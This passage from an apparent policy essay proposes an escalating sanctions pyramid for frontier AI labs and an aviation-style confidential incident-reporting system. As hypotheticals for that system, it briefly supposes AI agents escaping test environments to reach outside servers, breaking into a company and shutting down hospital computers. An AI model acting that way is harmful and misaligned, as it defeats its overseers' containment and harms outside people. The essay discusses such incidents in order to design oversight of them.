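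4. It imposes a daily fine that is larger than the profit from an early launch.
5. It extends the ban on release until the test is finished, perhaps with an exception for vetted users who need the model for defence.
6. If the lab releases the model anyway or refuses again with the next one, the regulator stops it from starting another large training run. Belfield suggests a way to enforce this, which is to deny the company the large concentration of advanced chips it would need.

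If the lab gives access at the fourth step, the fines stop and its next evaluation starts at the first step. The lab should be able to appeal from the second step onwards, to someone other than the official who wrote the letter.

Without the temporary ban in the second step, a lab could launch the model while the regulator was still sending letters. American merger law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it.

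The US government has the tools at the base of this pyramid and a few improvised sanctions near the top, but very little in between. When Amazon warned officials about Fable 5, the officials had no legal power to order a quick independent test or a short pause, and they went from a request to export controls within a day. The EU has more of the intermediate steps, since the Commission can escalate from a request for documents to an evaluation, a fine and a withdrawal.

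The harshest sanction works only if the lab believes the government will use it. A ban can also hurt the government, as the NSA's loss of Mythos 5 in June showed. A government that depends on a model will hesitate to ban it, and the lab knows that, so a fine the government is willing to impose may be a stronger threat.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the pyramid also has a weakness, because officials who spend years persuading a company may become too friendly with it. They proposed letting a public-interest group see the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations. A frontier lab could hardly show its unreleased models to a campaign group, but a security-cleared outside expert could check the regulator's reasons for not escalating.

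### A precedent from aviation

American aviation has combined compulsory and confidential reporting for 50 years. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

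The Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

Say a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, but nobody is hurt. She sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts remove her name and other identifying details, add the report to a public database and warn the industry if they see a pattern. If the FAA discovers the error in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if:

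- she broke the rule deliberately
- the event was an accident or a crime
- it showed that she wasn't qualified or competent to fly
- the FAA had found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years

Even with this immunity in place, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Under a separate FAA programme, companies can avoid a fine if they disclose an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stop it at once and fix the cause.

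A government could set up a similar system for AI. If an agent got out of its test environment and reached an outside server without doing serious damage, the lab would report it within ten days to a body that couldn't fine it. That body would warn other labs about the gap in their controls. If the agent shut down a hospital's computers, the lab would have to report to the regulator within 72 hours and would get no immunity. A lab would also get no immunity for a lesser incident if it had ignored a warning about the same gap.

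California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they don't offer immunity to a lab that reports a smaller mistake. CAISI could receive such reports because it can't punish anyone, but labs would need a firm rule against it passing their names to the White House or the Pentagon.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. Removing a pilot's name protects her identity because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and each model has recognisable features. A report that "a lab's agent broke into a software-hosting company" would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. The body might have to share some warnings only with other labs' security teams, particularly when a public description would teach attackers how to repeat the incident.

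Pilots also have a stronger personal reason than lab executives to report hazards, because they are on the plane. Executives may lose money after an accident with their model, but most of the harm is likely to fall on other people. Immunity alone may not persuade executives to report a fault that would delay a launch.

Investigators can check a pilot's account against radar, air-traffic recordings and the aircraft's flight recorders. With AI, the lab usually holds the records, so a government would need to require labs to preserve them and let investigators read them. Aviation regulators also license pilots and certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and they have decades of agreed standards for deciding whether a mistake was careless. The United States has no such licence for frontier models, and there is much less agreement about what a careful lab would have done. A regulator would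 need at least a rough standard of care before it could decide which mistakes deserved immunity.
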